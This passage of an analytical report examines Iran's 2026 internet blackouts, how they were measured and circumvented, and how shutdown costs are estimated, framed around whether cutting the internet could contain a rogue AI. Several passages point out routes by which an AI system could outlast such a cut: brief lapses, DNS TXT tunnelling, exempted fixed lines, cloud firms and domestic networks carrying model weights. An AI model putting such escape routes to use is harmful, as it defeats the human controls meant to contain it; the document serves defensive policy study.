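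A government spokesperson said the shutdown was meant to protect the country from cyberattacks and from drones that the enemy controlled over the internet. But Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, said publicly that one downed drone had used its own satellite link, which no restriction on Iran's internet could have affected. During the shutdown, people fleeing Tehran got lost because they couldn't use Google Maps, and millions lost access to updates about air raids.

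Iran also gave selected people better internet access. People with "white SIM cards", which were also sold on the black market, usually kept their international access during a shutdown. According to Deccan Herald's *Shutting down the web won't shut out spies*, the government gradually introduced a wider system of tiers, with faster internet for businesses, academics and journalists, because earlier plans had met strong resistance. Amir Rashidi, who runs Miaan Group's digital rights work, said restrictions had got worse with each shutdown. In one small example, when Anonymous and colleagues regained access to their server on 25 June 2025, most web traffic worked as it had before the war, but every QUIC connection they tried still failed.

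## Iran's two blackouts of 2026

Iran's government cut nearly the whole country off from the global internet twice in the first half of 2026, on 8 January during mass protests and on 28 February within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. The January blackout lasted between ten days and three weeks, depending on how one counts. At first it also took down domestic services, which the government had kept running in June 2025. The wartime blackout lasted almost three months. Domestic services stayed up, and the government let a growing number of approved people and companies back onto the global internet.

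### Before the cut

Protests over the cost of living began on 28 December 2025, and for the first eleven days the authorities disrupted the internet only in places where they expected trouble. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026), by the Miaan Group's Filterwatch project, describes outages around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and its universities while other districts stayed online. Phones and VPNs showed a connection, but apps would not load and the VPNs carried no data.

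These local cuts were too small to show up in national traffic figures, but Aceto and colleagues found a trace of them in data from Cloudflare, which tries to distinguish requests made by people from those made by automated programs. Human traffic fell to about 35 per cent of its maximum by 4 January, while the programs' share of traffic rose. Part of the fall may be due to a public holiday on 2 January. But Aceto and colleagues think an unreliable connection disrupts people's use much more than software's, which makes sense, since a person gives up on a page that won't load and a program can keep retrying. If so, slowing a network down would hinder an AI system very little.

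### The evening of 8 January

On 8 January the protests grew sharply, and the Supreme National Security Council ordered TIC, the state carrier that runs the main international gateway, to shut down the internet nationwide. Filterwatch does not give the hour of the order, so we can time only the fall in connectivity.

TIC began to withdraw its IPv6 routes at 11:42 GMT (3:12 p.m. in Tehran), the first sign of the blackout. By 11:50 the IPv6 address space announced by Iranian networks had dropped by 98.5 per cent, according to Filterwatch's *Iran* (2026), a technical report produced with several network monitors. Most users would not have noticed. Madory puts IPv6 at less than 1 per cent of the traffic into Iran by volume, although Cloudflare put its share of human traffic at about 12 per cent.

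Filterwatch believes the government wanted to push everyone onto IPv4, where its filters work better. That is plausible, because a government that relies on a filter has to close any path the filter can't inspect. Cloudflare thinks the withdrawal may have been a warning of the blackout but probably didn't directly cause it.

Nearly all of Iran's traffic used IPv4. That traffic started to fall at 16:30 GMT (8 p.m. in Tehran) and had almost stopped by 18:45, an onset time of two and a quarter hours, or about seven hours counting from the IPv6 withdrawal. About 98 per cent of Iran's IPv4 address space stayed in the world's routing tables, so TIC must have been discarding packets. At 19:00, when there was hardly any traffic left, TIC also dropped its links to several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom.

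A two-hour decline looks slow for a government that had a central gateway and had already carried out three big shutdowns. Egypt's operators had needed about 20 minutes. The measurements don't show the reason. If TIC had started discarding everything at once, traffic should have dropped suddenly. The gradual decline suggests that TIC blocked one link or operator after another, or that the operators were also shutting down their own networks.

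Even with a central gateway, the government needed the operators to cut domestic traffic that evening, because it also shut down services that never pass through the gateway. Filterwatch lists the National Information Network, mobile phones, landlines and even the white SIM cards of officials and other favoured people. Alireza Rafiei, the chief executive of Irancell, one of the largest mobile operators, lost his job over the shutdown. Public reports suggested that he had resisted it, but industry insiders said that he had disagreed about the technical method. His successor has close ties to the defence ministry.

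There are two explanations for why domestic services went down. IODA reports that Project Ainita, which follows Iran's networks, thought the shutdown looked rushed because it took out the domestic network and the white SIM cards, both of which had kept working in June 2025. Filterwatch argues that the government deliberately prioritized stopping the flow of information over keeping the economy going. Both explanations are probably partly right. The government can hardly have planned to cut off its own officials' phones. But engineers could have reversed a simple mistake within a day or so, and text messages stayed off for about a week. The state-aligned news agencies Fars and Tasnim also kept posting on Telegram and X throughout, so somebody had kept lines open for them.

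### How the January blackout ended

The government restored services in stages. Domestic text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, and by the 17th domestic messaging apps and the ride-hailing service Snapp were working again, at first only for verified accounts. Google Search came back on some mobile networks that afternoon, while Gmail stayed blocked or unreliable. Small amounts of other foreign traffic returned on 21 and 25 January, and Cloudflare saw a fuller recovery from the 27th.

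This gradual return explains why the published durations differ so much. Aceto and colleagues count about ten days, ending with the first signs of recovery on 18 January. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, who relied on daily scans, count 17 days, ending on 25 January. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) gives 20 days, which roughly matches the timing of the fuller recovery.

Even then, internet access was only partly restored. On 12 February traffic was at 58.9 per cent of its pre-blackout level, according to Filterwatch, and YouTube had barely returned. WhatsApp had generally worked before 8 January, but OONI's tests now showed it was completely blocked. The government was using an allowlist, which Aceto and colleagues say included search engines, email, app stores, Google Maps, GitHub and ChatGPT.

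### The wartime blackout

*Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that most traffic to Iran disappeared at 07:06 GMT (10:36 a.m. in Tehran) on 28 February, and some of the rest at 11:47 GMT. The main drop was more abrupt than in January, perhaps because the government now had practice, but traffic took over four and a half hours to reach its lowest steady level. NetBlocks estimated connectivity at about 4 per cent of its ordinary level that day, and at 1 per cent within 24 hours.

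Sources give the length of this blackout as 86, 87 or 88 days, and all of them end it on 26 May. Counting from 28 February gives 87 days, or 88 if both the first and last days count. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka get 86 because they start on 1 March. They used one scan a day, and the 28 February scan showed only that an unusual number of machines had stopped responding. In the next day's scan, 99.1 per cent of the machines no longer responded. The traffic records have a much finer time resolution than a daily scan, so 28 February is the better date.

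On 26 May Iran's vice-president announced that the government had begun restoring access. From about 11:00 GMT, Cloudflare saw traffic rise to roughly 15 times the previous week's level. At that day's peak, traffic was still only 40 per cent of its highest level so far in 2026, and 91.6 per cent of web requests came from Tehran. Tehran's share may be overstated, because location databases often place an operator's addresses at its head office. IPv6 traffic had not returned.

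Access was still poor months later. In *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026), users said at the end of June that connections had become slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. In October the two biggest mobile operators raised their prices by up to 40 per cent. Freedom House gave Iran 9 out of 100 for internet freedom that year, and VOA reports that Iran's score had fallen further than that of any other country assessed.

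In November Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the state body for internet policy, said restrictions would continue to stop the United States and Israel from influencing public opinion. He called this a restriction, not a shutdown, according to Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026). Lawmakers have also received a draft bill that would tighten censorship and limit access. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* compares it to an earlier bill that the authorities abandoned after an outcry.

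### What the measurements got wrong

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, at Carleton University in Canada, tracked both blackouts using routing tables, daily scans and their own probes. Any one of these would have been misleading by itself.

The routing tables barely changed during either blackout or when service returned. Networks kept announcing their usual 80 to 88 per cent of the prefixes registered to Iran throughout both blackouts, and the share rose only from 85.9 to 86.1 per cent when service was restored on 26 May.

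The scans came from Censys, a company that tries addresses across the internet every day and lists the machines that respond. Before January, Censys could see about 935,000 machines in Iran. The number fell to 19,000 on 24 January, and from late March to early April it stayed at around 10,000 to 11,000, about 1 per cent of normal. Even that could be too high on some days, because Censys keeps a machine on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops responding. On 18 March it listed 9,873 machines, but only about 3,700 were still responding.

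The scans became badly inaccurate after each blackout ended. Censys's count of Iranian machines online rose to more than 3.3 million, 3.6 times its old level. The count for Turkey, which Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used for comparison, hardly changed.

About 89 per cent of the machines listed after each restoration answered on port 5353. A port is a numbered channel for one kind of service, and devices such as printers use this one to announce themselves on a local network. To see whether these machines existed, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent a standard request to all 256 addresses in each of 20 blocks. At four of their five test locations, they received answers from about 93 per cent of the addresses. Every answer was the same 46 bytes. Some came from addresses that networks reserve for their own use and that no device can have. The answers stopped when the researchers changed the request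 to ask for a name that did not exist.

Real devices would not behave like this, so Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that equipment at Iran's international gateway was generating the replies. They don't establish a motive, and the replies may only be a side effect of the filtering equipment. These false replies also explain an apparent recovery in the middle of the wartime blackout, when the count rose from about 11,000 on 6 April to 73,000 on 19 May although almost nobody had regained access.

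Their own probes had the opposite weakness, because they could overstate the outage. From servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York, they tested one address in each of 4,417 Iranian prefixes. In April about 97 per cent gave no reply, but an address may fail to reply because no machine uses it or because a firewall blocks unsolicited traffic. After the restoration only about 10.5 per cent of the prefixes were reachable, up from 2 per cent, so the probes alone would make Iran look almost entirely offline even then.

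The probes were much better at showing change. About 430 prefixes became reachable within 18 hours on 26 May, and they were the same ones from all five locations. This suggests a single central decision, carried out at the gateway. Establishing who was online took all three methods, and anyone trying to confirm that a network was fully isolated would have the same difficulty.

### Who stayed connected

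Some machines kept responding throughout the most severe part of the wartime blackout. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka listed those that Censys saw on at least 12 of 14 days between 22 March and 6 April, then checked whether the routes to them passed through Iran's gateways. The main machines are listed below.

| Network | What it is | Machines | Routes through Iran's gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCCI | Mobile operator | 2,484 | 100% |
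| HostIran | Hosting company | 1,228 | 100% |
| ArvanCloud | Cloud company | 1,024 | 2% |
| SabaIdea | Owner of the video site Aparat | 779 | 77% |
| SGHL1 | Foreign-hosted network | 512 | 0% |
| TCI | State telecoms company | 418 | 100% |
| DCI | State backbone | 319 | 100% |
| TIC | International gateway | 186 | 100% |
| Irancell | Mobile operator | 69 | 100% |

Most of the machines that were really behind the gateway were infrastructure. MCCI's machines belonged to the core of its mobile network, not to its customers. The state needed this equipment to keep domestic phone and data services running. HostIran's customers may have included approved businesses.

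ArvanCloud seems to have survived because most of the servers outsiders could reach were already outside Iran. It uses anycast, in which servers in several countries share one address and traffic goes to a nearby one, so a probe from Frankfurt would probably have reached a server in Europe. SGHL1 and several smaller networks appear as Iranian in location databases, but their traffic did not pass through Iran even before the blackout. Their survival therefore does not show whether a machine in Tehran could reach the outside world.

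Five of SabaIdea's 15 prefixes ran through a British content delivery company, which keeps copies of its customers' files on servers around the world. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka point out that TIC could not have blocked those addresses without disrupting the company's other customers. The other ten prefixes went through TIC and were subject to the shutdown.

IPinfo (2026), a company that catalogues internet addresses, also found that state infrastructure and some commercial cloud providers stayed online, but it included academic institutions as well. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found almost no university machines online. The University of Tehran and Sharif University each had none on at least 12 of the 14 days, and the machines that seemed to appear there briefly in mid-March came from invented replies. IPinfo may have counted some of those replies, or it may have measured the universities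 at another time. The government restored the universities' access for several hours on 9 January through the separate academic gateway.

### Approved people

White SIM cards were the simplest form of approved access. During the January blackout, government adviser Mohammad Marandi gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters. Approval could also depend on loyalty. A Telegram channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, resumed posting on 13 January, the day he publicly condemned the protests.

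Businesses had a slower route to internet access. In a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a promise not to misuse the connection. On 14 April the government launched a broader scheme called Internet Pro, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). IPinfo lists holders of commercial cards, registered freelancers and academics among those eligible. Mobile operators advertised the scheme while most of their customers were still offline.

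These exemptions let more traffic through during the wartime blackout than during the one in January. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that traffic in a recent ten-day period of the wartime blackout was orders of magnitude larger than in the first ten days of the January blackout, when the broad system of exemptions did not yet exist. Traffic was still only a small fraction of normal, but it had been growing for a month because the government kept exempting people and companies whose work depended on foreign connections.

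Approved users also shared their access with others. The government reportedly cracked down on them in mid-March, and Madory saw the remaining traffic fall on March 15. On March 12, a routing fault at a major fixed-line operator had coincided with 40 minutes of restored internet service. Madory thinks the fault may have lifted the block for that network. A lapse this short could be long enough for software that kept trying to connect.

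### Satellite terminals

Starlink did not depend on the gateway. Civil rights groups had helped smuggle roughly 50,000 terminals into Iran since the protests of 2022, according to press reports that Aceto and colleagues cite. On 13 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Starlink was giving Iranians free access.

The government responded by jamming the signal. Reports of heavy jamming began on 11 January, and terminals in some areas at times lost up to 80 per cent of their packets. At that rate a video call is impossible, but a program that keeps resending could still move small files. Other areas had milder interference or none. The government would have needed many jammers to cover the whole country.

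The Iranian government also tried to frighten people out of using Starlink terminals. A recent law treats using Starlink as espionage, punishable by death. It is unclear how many terminals the authorities have seized. In November 2025 an arm of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, asked Iran to find and disable the terminals as best it could. It also urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration, to have the operator switch them off. But it cannot enforce this, and Madory reports that the service continued. Iran now wants its own satellite internet service.

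The number of people Starlink reached is uncertain. At Myanmar's rate of about 100 people per terminal, 50,000 terminals could serve five million. Filterwatch reported only that terminals gave access to "thousands of people" in January. It may have counted only the users its volunteers knew about. Jamming and the fear of arrest also probably kept many other owners from using their terminals or sharing them. Even tens of thousands of users would be well under 1 per cent of the population.

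### Messages without the outside

More people used tools that ran over domestic connections. Volunteers set up servers for a decentralised messaging app, and Filterwatch estimates that hundreds of thousands of people used it. The app needed at least part of the domestic network, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with Filterwatch's statement that the authorities shut that network down. Perhaps some of the network stayed up, or most people joined the app after the network returned in mid-January.

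Noghteha, an Iranian version of the Bluetooth messaging app Bitchat, works without internet or mobile service. One app-tracking site recorded more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. This figure is a poor measure of how many Iranians used it during the blackout, since people inside the country would have had to download it before the evening of the 8th or copy it from someone else. Nobody has independently checked its security, and researchers had already found serious flaws in Bitchat.

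Tools that need an ordinary internet connection were almost useless when the blackouts were strictest. Aceto and colleagues say that none could work in January, and Filterwatch heard of only minor successes. People shared proxy settings wherever they could, even in the comments on approved news sites.

Cloudflare's January data, which Filterwatch reproduces, may show another method of getting around the blackout. Requests from Iran to Cloudflare's address directory grew from 16 January, and much of the increase was in requests for TXT records, which can hold any short text. Some circumvention tools hide data in such requests, because a filter that blocks web pages may still let address lookups through. The increase is consistent with people using these tools but does not prove that they did. This method is slow, but software could use it without human help.

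Psiphon recovered as soon as the block loosened. Madory reports that it reached over four million daily users as traffic returned in late January, compared with nearly 1.5 million at the height of the June 2025 shutdown. Aceto and colleagues, however, write that OONI's tests still found Psiphon blocked after the blackout. Both reports may be accurate, because a test can fail on one type of connection while users get through on another.

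### Whether the blackouts achieved their aims

The government said both shutdowns were for national security. In January, the more obvious purpose was to stop the protests and hide from the world how the government was doing it. Security forces killed thousands of people that month, so, as in 2019, nobody can separate the blackout's effect on the protests from the effect of the violence.

There is better evidence that the shutdown hid the killings, at least for a time. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026), published in late January by the British research institute Chatham House, said that less and less information was getting out and that many people feared the death toll was far higher than some estimates. Some news got out, but much less than 92 million people with working phones would have sent.

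During the war the government said the blackout was denying intelligence to the enemy and protecting the country from cyberattacks. The analyst Sara Bazoobandi, whom Madory cites, argues that it did not meaningfully limit the military capabilities of Iran's enemies. The bombing continued daily. The exemptions also fit the stated purpose badly. As the Tehran University sociologist Javadi Yeganeh complained, some of the people with full access were military officials and diplomats, who would seem likelier targets for a cyberattack than ordinary citizens. In early March a government spokesperson said access was going to those who could "carry the voice of the government further".

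The wartime blackout was much more effective at controlling what most Iranians could see and say. It kept traffic at or below a few per cent of normal for 87 days, and the state could sustain it that long because domestic services worked well enough. Aghamiri said in November that banking, ride-hailing and messaging now keep running when the outside connection is off, but admitted that the National Information Network was still short of its target. The government never cut foreign traffic to zero and doesn't seem to have wanted to, since its own officials, broadcasters and favoured businesses were using what was left.

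## What shutdowns cost, and how the figures are made

A government that cut off the internet to stop an AI system would also stop part of its own economy, and the size of that loss would help decide how long it could keep the internet off. Estimates of such losses vary widely. For one day without the internet in India, two published methods give figures that differ by a factor of 21. Each estimate has to compare what people produced with what they would have produced online. Nobody can observe the second amount, so every estimate depends on a formula or on somebody's judgement.

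### Egypt's five days, by several methods

Within days of the internet's return to Egypt in 2011, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, put the direct cost of the shutdown at $90 million or more. It took the revenue that the blocked telecoms and internet services normally earned, about $18 million a day, and multiplied it by five days. CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) points out that this leaves out losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centres. If a Cairo call centre lost its foreign clients for a week, the OECD's figure would include the fees it normally paid for internet service but not its lost sales.

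In a statement that Werthein (2011) reposted in *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services*, the OECD also said that the blocked services were worth roughly 3 to 4 per cent of annual GDP. This figure measures the size of the services, and a year without them could damage the economy by much more. Some later writers misread it as the amount by which a year-long shutdown would have shrunk the economy.

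West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, tried to include the effects on other industries. His formula for a nationwide shutdown, which he developed at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, comes to this:

Cost = annual GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × digital share of GDP × 2.54

The digital share comes from a consultancy's projections of internet spending and investment, which averaged 4.9 per cent of GDP in developing countries. The 2.54 is 1 for the direct cost plus 1.54 for the indirect cost, based on a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. For a regional shutdown, West also multiplies by the share of the population affected, and for a mobile shutdown by the share of people with a mobile subscription.

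Both methods can be applied to Egypt's five-day shutdown using an annual GDP of $219 billion. This is close to Egypt's actual output in 2010, and the OECD's numbers imply it if the blocked services made up 3 per cent of GDP. An economy of that size produces $3 billion in five days. The OECD's method takes 3 per cent of that, or $90 million. West's takes 4.9 per cent, or $147 million, and multiplies it by 2.54 to get $373 million, about four times the OECD's figure.

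Both calculations use the same GDP and number of days, so they differ only in the share of the economy counted as digital and in whether knock-on losses are added. Neither the digital share nor the multiplier for knock-on losses was measured in Egypt during the shutdown. The multiplier is more doubtful because it describes jobs that the internet industry supports over years. A café that sells lunch to programmers doesn't lose their business because their connection is down for five days.

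Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, uses a third method. It starts from earlier research in which doubling mobile data use raised annual growth in GDP per person by half a percentage point on average. Deloitte assumes that losing all mobile data would lower growth by the same amount, divides the yearly effect by 365, and scales the result up to include fixed lines. The estimated daily cost per ten million people is $23.6 million in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones and $0.6 million in countries where fewer than 49 per cent of people are online. Deloitte says these figures may be upper bounds for very short shutdowns. They could also be too low, since losing a connection probably hurts a business more than doubling its data use helps.

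Egypt had about 80 million people in 2011, most of them not yet online, so Deloitte's method gives only $24 million for the five days. Deloitte also ran two other calculations as a check. The table shows the results of all three calculations for Egypt.

| Method | Per day | Five days |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: revenue of the blocked services | $18 million | $90 million |
| West: digital share of GDP, with multiplier | $75 million | $373 million |
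| Deloitte: effect of data use on growth | $4.8 million | $24 million |
| Deloitte's check: spending on the internet | $17.6 million | $88 million |
| Deloitte's check: effect of broadband access on GDP | $84 million | $420 million |

Deloitte warns that the last method may overstate the cost in poorly connected countries. Even without that method, the highest estimate is more than 15 times the lowest.

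### Two online calculators

Many figures in news reports come from NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST), which anyone can use online. It builds on West's formula and on one that CIPESA, an African technology policy group, designed for sub-Saharan countries. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates". Its founder, Alp Toker, told Gillian Trudeau of the magazine Index on Censorship that NetBlocks made the tool because ordinary campaigning for free expression often has too little effect, whereas "financial figures make authorities listen". Top10VPN, a company that reviews VPNs, also used COST for the annual totals in *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, so those totals share the tool's assumptions.

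COST's June 2026 estimate for a 24-hour shutdown in Egypt was $125.1 million, according to Iran Press News, an Iranian opposition site. That is seven times the OECD's daily figure for 2011. Part of the increase is real, because many more Egyptians now work and shop online, and part comes from the change of method.

The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator instead relies on what happened to the economies of countries that had shutdowns. Governments often cut the internet during riots and wars, which damage an economy anyway. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, try to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the unrest, using data on 92 countries. They first predict how likely a shutdown was, or how long it would last, from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns. They then test whether the predicted shutdowns are associated with lower GDP, after allowing for inflation,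 education and a few other factors.

The method works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by making a new shutdown more likely. That is hard to accept, because Tagat and colleagues write that the economic shock of a shutdown lasts a long time. If so, last year's shutdown lowers this year's GDP directly. They describe their results as correlations that can't show cause and effect. When they allowed for Covid-19, the link between shutdowns and GDP was no longer statistically significant.

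In an example from the Internet Society (2025), a ten-day total shutdown in India costs $83 million. The calculation multiplies ten days of India's output, about $279 billion after adjusting for local prices, by 0.085 per cent, the assumed effect of a shutdown. It then multiplies by 0.35, because 35 per cent of India's shutdowns that year cut off the whole internet in some area and the rest only blocked particular services. This last step is odd, because the cost of a total shutdown shouldn't depend on how often the government blocked only particular services at other times. Without that step, the answer would be $237 million.

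Tagat and colleagues compared their method with COST for a one-day shutdown in India. COST put the loss at $1.43 billion. Their method put it at $67.9 million, which is still eight times the daily figure in the Internet Society's later example. They also report that each extra day offline costs an average of $86.58 per person. For India's 1.4 billion people, that would be about $120 billion a day, more than four times the country's daily output, so the average can't be used for India.

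### India, Kashmir and Myanmar

India's government has never cut off the whole country, so a daily national figure is hypothetical. West's estimate of $968 million covers 22 actual disruptions in the year to June 2016. More than a week without mobile internet around the northern city of Rohtak accounts for $190 million of that. His formula assumes that people in each affected place produce as much, and depend on the internet as much, as the average Indian.

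The local chamber of commerce estimated the Kashmir valley's losses at $2.4 billion for the first four months of the shutdown, or about $20 million a day. At Deloitte's rate for its least connected group of countries, which includes India, four months offline would cost the valley's seven million people only about $50 million. The chamber's figure is probably closer to what businesses lost, but businesses also had no phones, and troops restricted movement. Deloitte's method is meant to isolate the effect of the internet, but it relies on averages from countries where life was otherwise normal. The cost of the internet cut alone probably lies between the two estimates.

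The World Bank estimated that shutdowns in Myanmar cost nearly $2.8 billion from February to December 2021, according to Tagat and colleagues. That averages about $8.4 million a day, although the junta kept changing what it cut during those months. In the World Bank's survey, more than a third of companies said that limited internet access had severely constrained their business. The survey result is better evidence than the total because companies were reporting on internet access specifically, and the coup and the pandemic also damaged the economy that year.

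GDP-based methods also give low cost estimates for long local blackouts in places such as Sagaing, where people are poor and the official accounts omit much of what they produce.

### Iran in 2026

Several of the estimates for Iran come from officials and business leaders inside the country. Anews' *Iran's internet shutdown causes daily losses of over $20 million* (2026) reports the lowest, given by the head of the country's professional body for computer engineers. BirGün's *İran'da internet kesintisinin bilançosu* (2026) quotes the communications minister and a senior member of the Chamber of Commerce. The Zambian Observer's *Iran internet shutdowns cost $31 million a day, official says* quotes an official of Tehran's guild of technology companies. The last figure in the table comes from COST, as reported by Iran Press News.

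| Who made the estimate | When | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ali Hakim-Javadi, Computer Engineers Organization | January | $20.6 million, direct losses only |
| Sattar Hashemi, communications minister | January | $34.5 million |
| Afshin Kolahi, Iran Chamber of Commerce | April | $30–40 million direct, $70–80 million indirect |
| Jahangir Aghazadeh, Tehran technology guild | April | Up to $31 million |
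| NetBlocks, using COST | June | $37.4 million |

Most of these figures for direct losses are close together, but they may not be independent. Aghazadeh estimated 50 trillion rials. The rial had been losing value, so that sum would have been worth more in dollars in January, perhaps about as much as the minister's estimate. COST uses general economic data, not observations of what Iranians lost.

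Sources differ on what Kolahi's higher figure, $70–80 million a day, covers. NIAC (2026), an Iranian-American advocacy group, uses it for direct and indirect losses together. BirGün applies it to indirect losses alone, which would bring the total to $100–120 million a day.

Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, gave a far smaller figure at a press conference reported by Mehr News. He separated bomb damage to communications, about $335 million, from the income firms lost because of the internet cut. He put the lost income at 16.3 trillion tomans, or about $107 million at the exchange rate his other numbers imply. At the daily rate his minister gave, Iran would have lost that much in three days.

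The gap is probably mainly because Chitsaz counted the communications and digital industries, while the minister meant the whole economy, including shops that sell through Instagram. His figures are also inconsistent, because he put losses for large online platforms at 55 trillion tomans but total losses at 16.3 trillion.

By early May, NetBlocks had estimated that 70 days offline had cost more than $2.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed relayed. This is almost exactly 70 times $37.4 million. The Iranian financial newspaper *Donya-e-Eqtesad* put the loss at about $2.5 billion. A direct cost of a few billion dollars for the whole 87-day blackout is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

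### Delayed sales and closed firms

These methods generally count every sale missed during a shutdown as lost, though many are only delayed. Someone who can't order shoes on Monday can order them on Thursday, and a factory can work overtime to catch up. Other sales are lost for good. Deloitte describes a disruption in 2016, a few days before Mother's Day, when some florists could not receive orders in one of their busiest weeks. A shutdown of a few hours therefore probably costs less than the estimates, unless it comes at a bad time.

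The daily cost can also rise as a shutdown continues. Deloitte cites an estimate that ten days offline would cost makers of electrical and car parts in the American Midwest more than $85 million, with heavier losses towards the end. This is probably because their customers would have used up their stocks of parts by then.

The best-measured harm in Iran is to payments. Shafaq News, citing the Iranian agency Fars, reports that people made at least 246 million fewer electronic payments than expected during 41 days of blackout that winter. The data came from Shaparak, which runs Iran's electronic payment network. The missing payments were worth 148 trillion tomans. The report compares this with 32 trillion tomans of bomb damage to the electricity grid and argues that the shutdown did more harm than the bombs.

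The comparison is misleading because a destroyed power station is a definite loss, while a missing card payment may mean that somebody paid in cash or bought the same thing later. Some people would also have shopped less during a war even without a shutdown.

Some businesses never recover from a shutdown. In January the government said that many online firms could not survive more than three weeks offline, according to SBS News' *'An old move'* (2026). The wartime blackout lasted more than twelve weeks. By late April, between a sixth and a fifth of workers at digital companies faced layoffs, NIAC reports. The owner of a Tehran clothing company with 50 to 60 employees told Bloomberg that the layoffs were mainly due to the "digital siege" rather than the bombs. Iran's vice-president for women's affairs warned that women were suffering more than men because women run most of the small businesses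 that sell online.

Saffron exporters lost touch with their foreign buyers, and rivals in Afghanistan and elsewhere reportedly began registering Iranian varieties under their own brands. Buyers who have found other suppliers may not return once the internet is restored. Hakim-Javadi said his figure of $20.6 million a day left out emigration by skilled workers, capital leaving the country and lost investor confidence. After the war, the communications minister said it was hard to talk about large investments in the digital economy while people were asking how long the internet would stay on, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics. The OECD had warned Egypt in 2011 that it would find it much harder to attract foreign companies, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011).

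These totals barely include harm to patients and people who need aid. West notes that Pakistan's 2015 shutdown of mobile service within five kilometres of a military parade affected a major hospital. His formula would count the patients only as a small share of the country's population. The hour that the Kashmir surgeon spent waiting for intensive-care guidelines had almost no effect on GDP.

### What exemptions save and what they leave open

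Governments can lower the cost by letting some traffic through, as Egypt did by leaving its banks' internet provider connected for the first few days. Myanmar cut the internet for eight hours a night on 72 nights, which adds up to 24 full days. A formula that counted only hours would include the cost of all 24, even though most businesses would have been closed for much of that time. Iran's evening cuts to mobile internet in 2022 also avoided office hours.

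A domestic network also reduces the cost of a daytime shutdown, though Iran's protected banking and public services much better than businesses built on foreign platforms. In March 2026, with the global internet cut off, Iran had only about 8 per cent fewer electronic payments than a year earlier, according to Shafaq News. The minister said that the government's online services had handled more than a billion transactions in about 40 days of crisis. But online sales fell by 80 per cent at the worst point, NIAC reports, and many small sellers depended on Instagram.

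Each of these ways to reduce the cost would also leave an AI system with a connection. Myanmar's fixed lines stayed on for 16 hours a day. In that time, a single 100-megabit-per-second line could have carried 720 gigabytes, enough for the weights of many large models. A domestic network would let copies of the system inside the country communicate with each other. The businesses with the strongest case for an exemption include cloud companies and banks, which own or rent the kind of computers an AI system would need.

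Slowing the internet down costs less than shutting it off, but it does not disconnect anything. Deloitte estimates that halving broadband speeds costs 0.15 per cent of a day's GDP, compared with between 0.4 and 1.9 per cent for a full shutdown in its examples.

A government would have to remove the exemptions that make long shutdowns affordable to isolate an AI system. Iran's government did something close to this in January 2026, but began restoring domestic services after about a week.

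### Economies that depend on the cloud

In Egypt in 2011, most companies could still open their own files during the shutdown. Many now keep their accounts, stock records and customer lists on rented servers, and their staff log in through another company's service. Even in Iran, Chitsaz said, digital businesses depended on foreign servers, databases, backups and login services, and their security software needed constant updates from abroad. He thought they could cope with a few hours offline, but that a long nationwide shutdown was an economic shock.

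West estimated that a week without the internet would cost the United States at least $54.1 billion. His estimate for a year, quoted by Boing Boing (2016), was at least $2.8 trillion. Deloitte's rate for highly connected countries, applied to the US population of roughly 320 million at the time, gives only about $5.3 billion for the week.

Even the higher figure could be too low for an economy that depends on the cloud. West counted 6 per cent of the American economy as digital and assumed that the rest would be harmed only through the multiplier. A warehouse belongs to the other 94 per cent, but if its stock system runs on a server it can't reach, staff don't know what is on the shelves and the lorries leave empty. The cost then depends on which systems fail and whether staff can do the work another way, and the formula includes neither.

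West's figure for a year is roughly his figure for a week multiplied by 52, and NetBlocks's total for Iran likewise seems to be a daily rate multiplied by 70. The real daily cost would change over time. In the first hours, people would mostly postpone things. Over the following days, stocks and cash would run out and the losses would grow. Later, surviving firms would move their records to their own machines or go back to paper, so the daily loss might fall, but the damage from closed firms and departed workers would remain. Iran's government also exempted more and more businesses during the 70 days, so the last day probably cost less than an early one.

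A cloud-dependent economy would therefore probably lose a larger share of its output in the first weeks than Egypt, Myanmar or Iran did, but nobody can calculate how much larger by scaling up those countries' figures. RAND's report on countering a rogue AI warns of economic harm from shutting down the global internet. These methods would be even less useful for estimating that harm, because the figures come from countries that went offline while their trading partners and the foreign companies that ran their software stayed online.

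## Whether the countries that host AI could cut themselves off, and whether the whole internet could be cut

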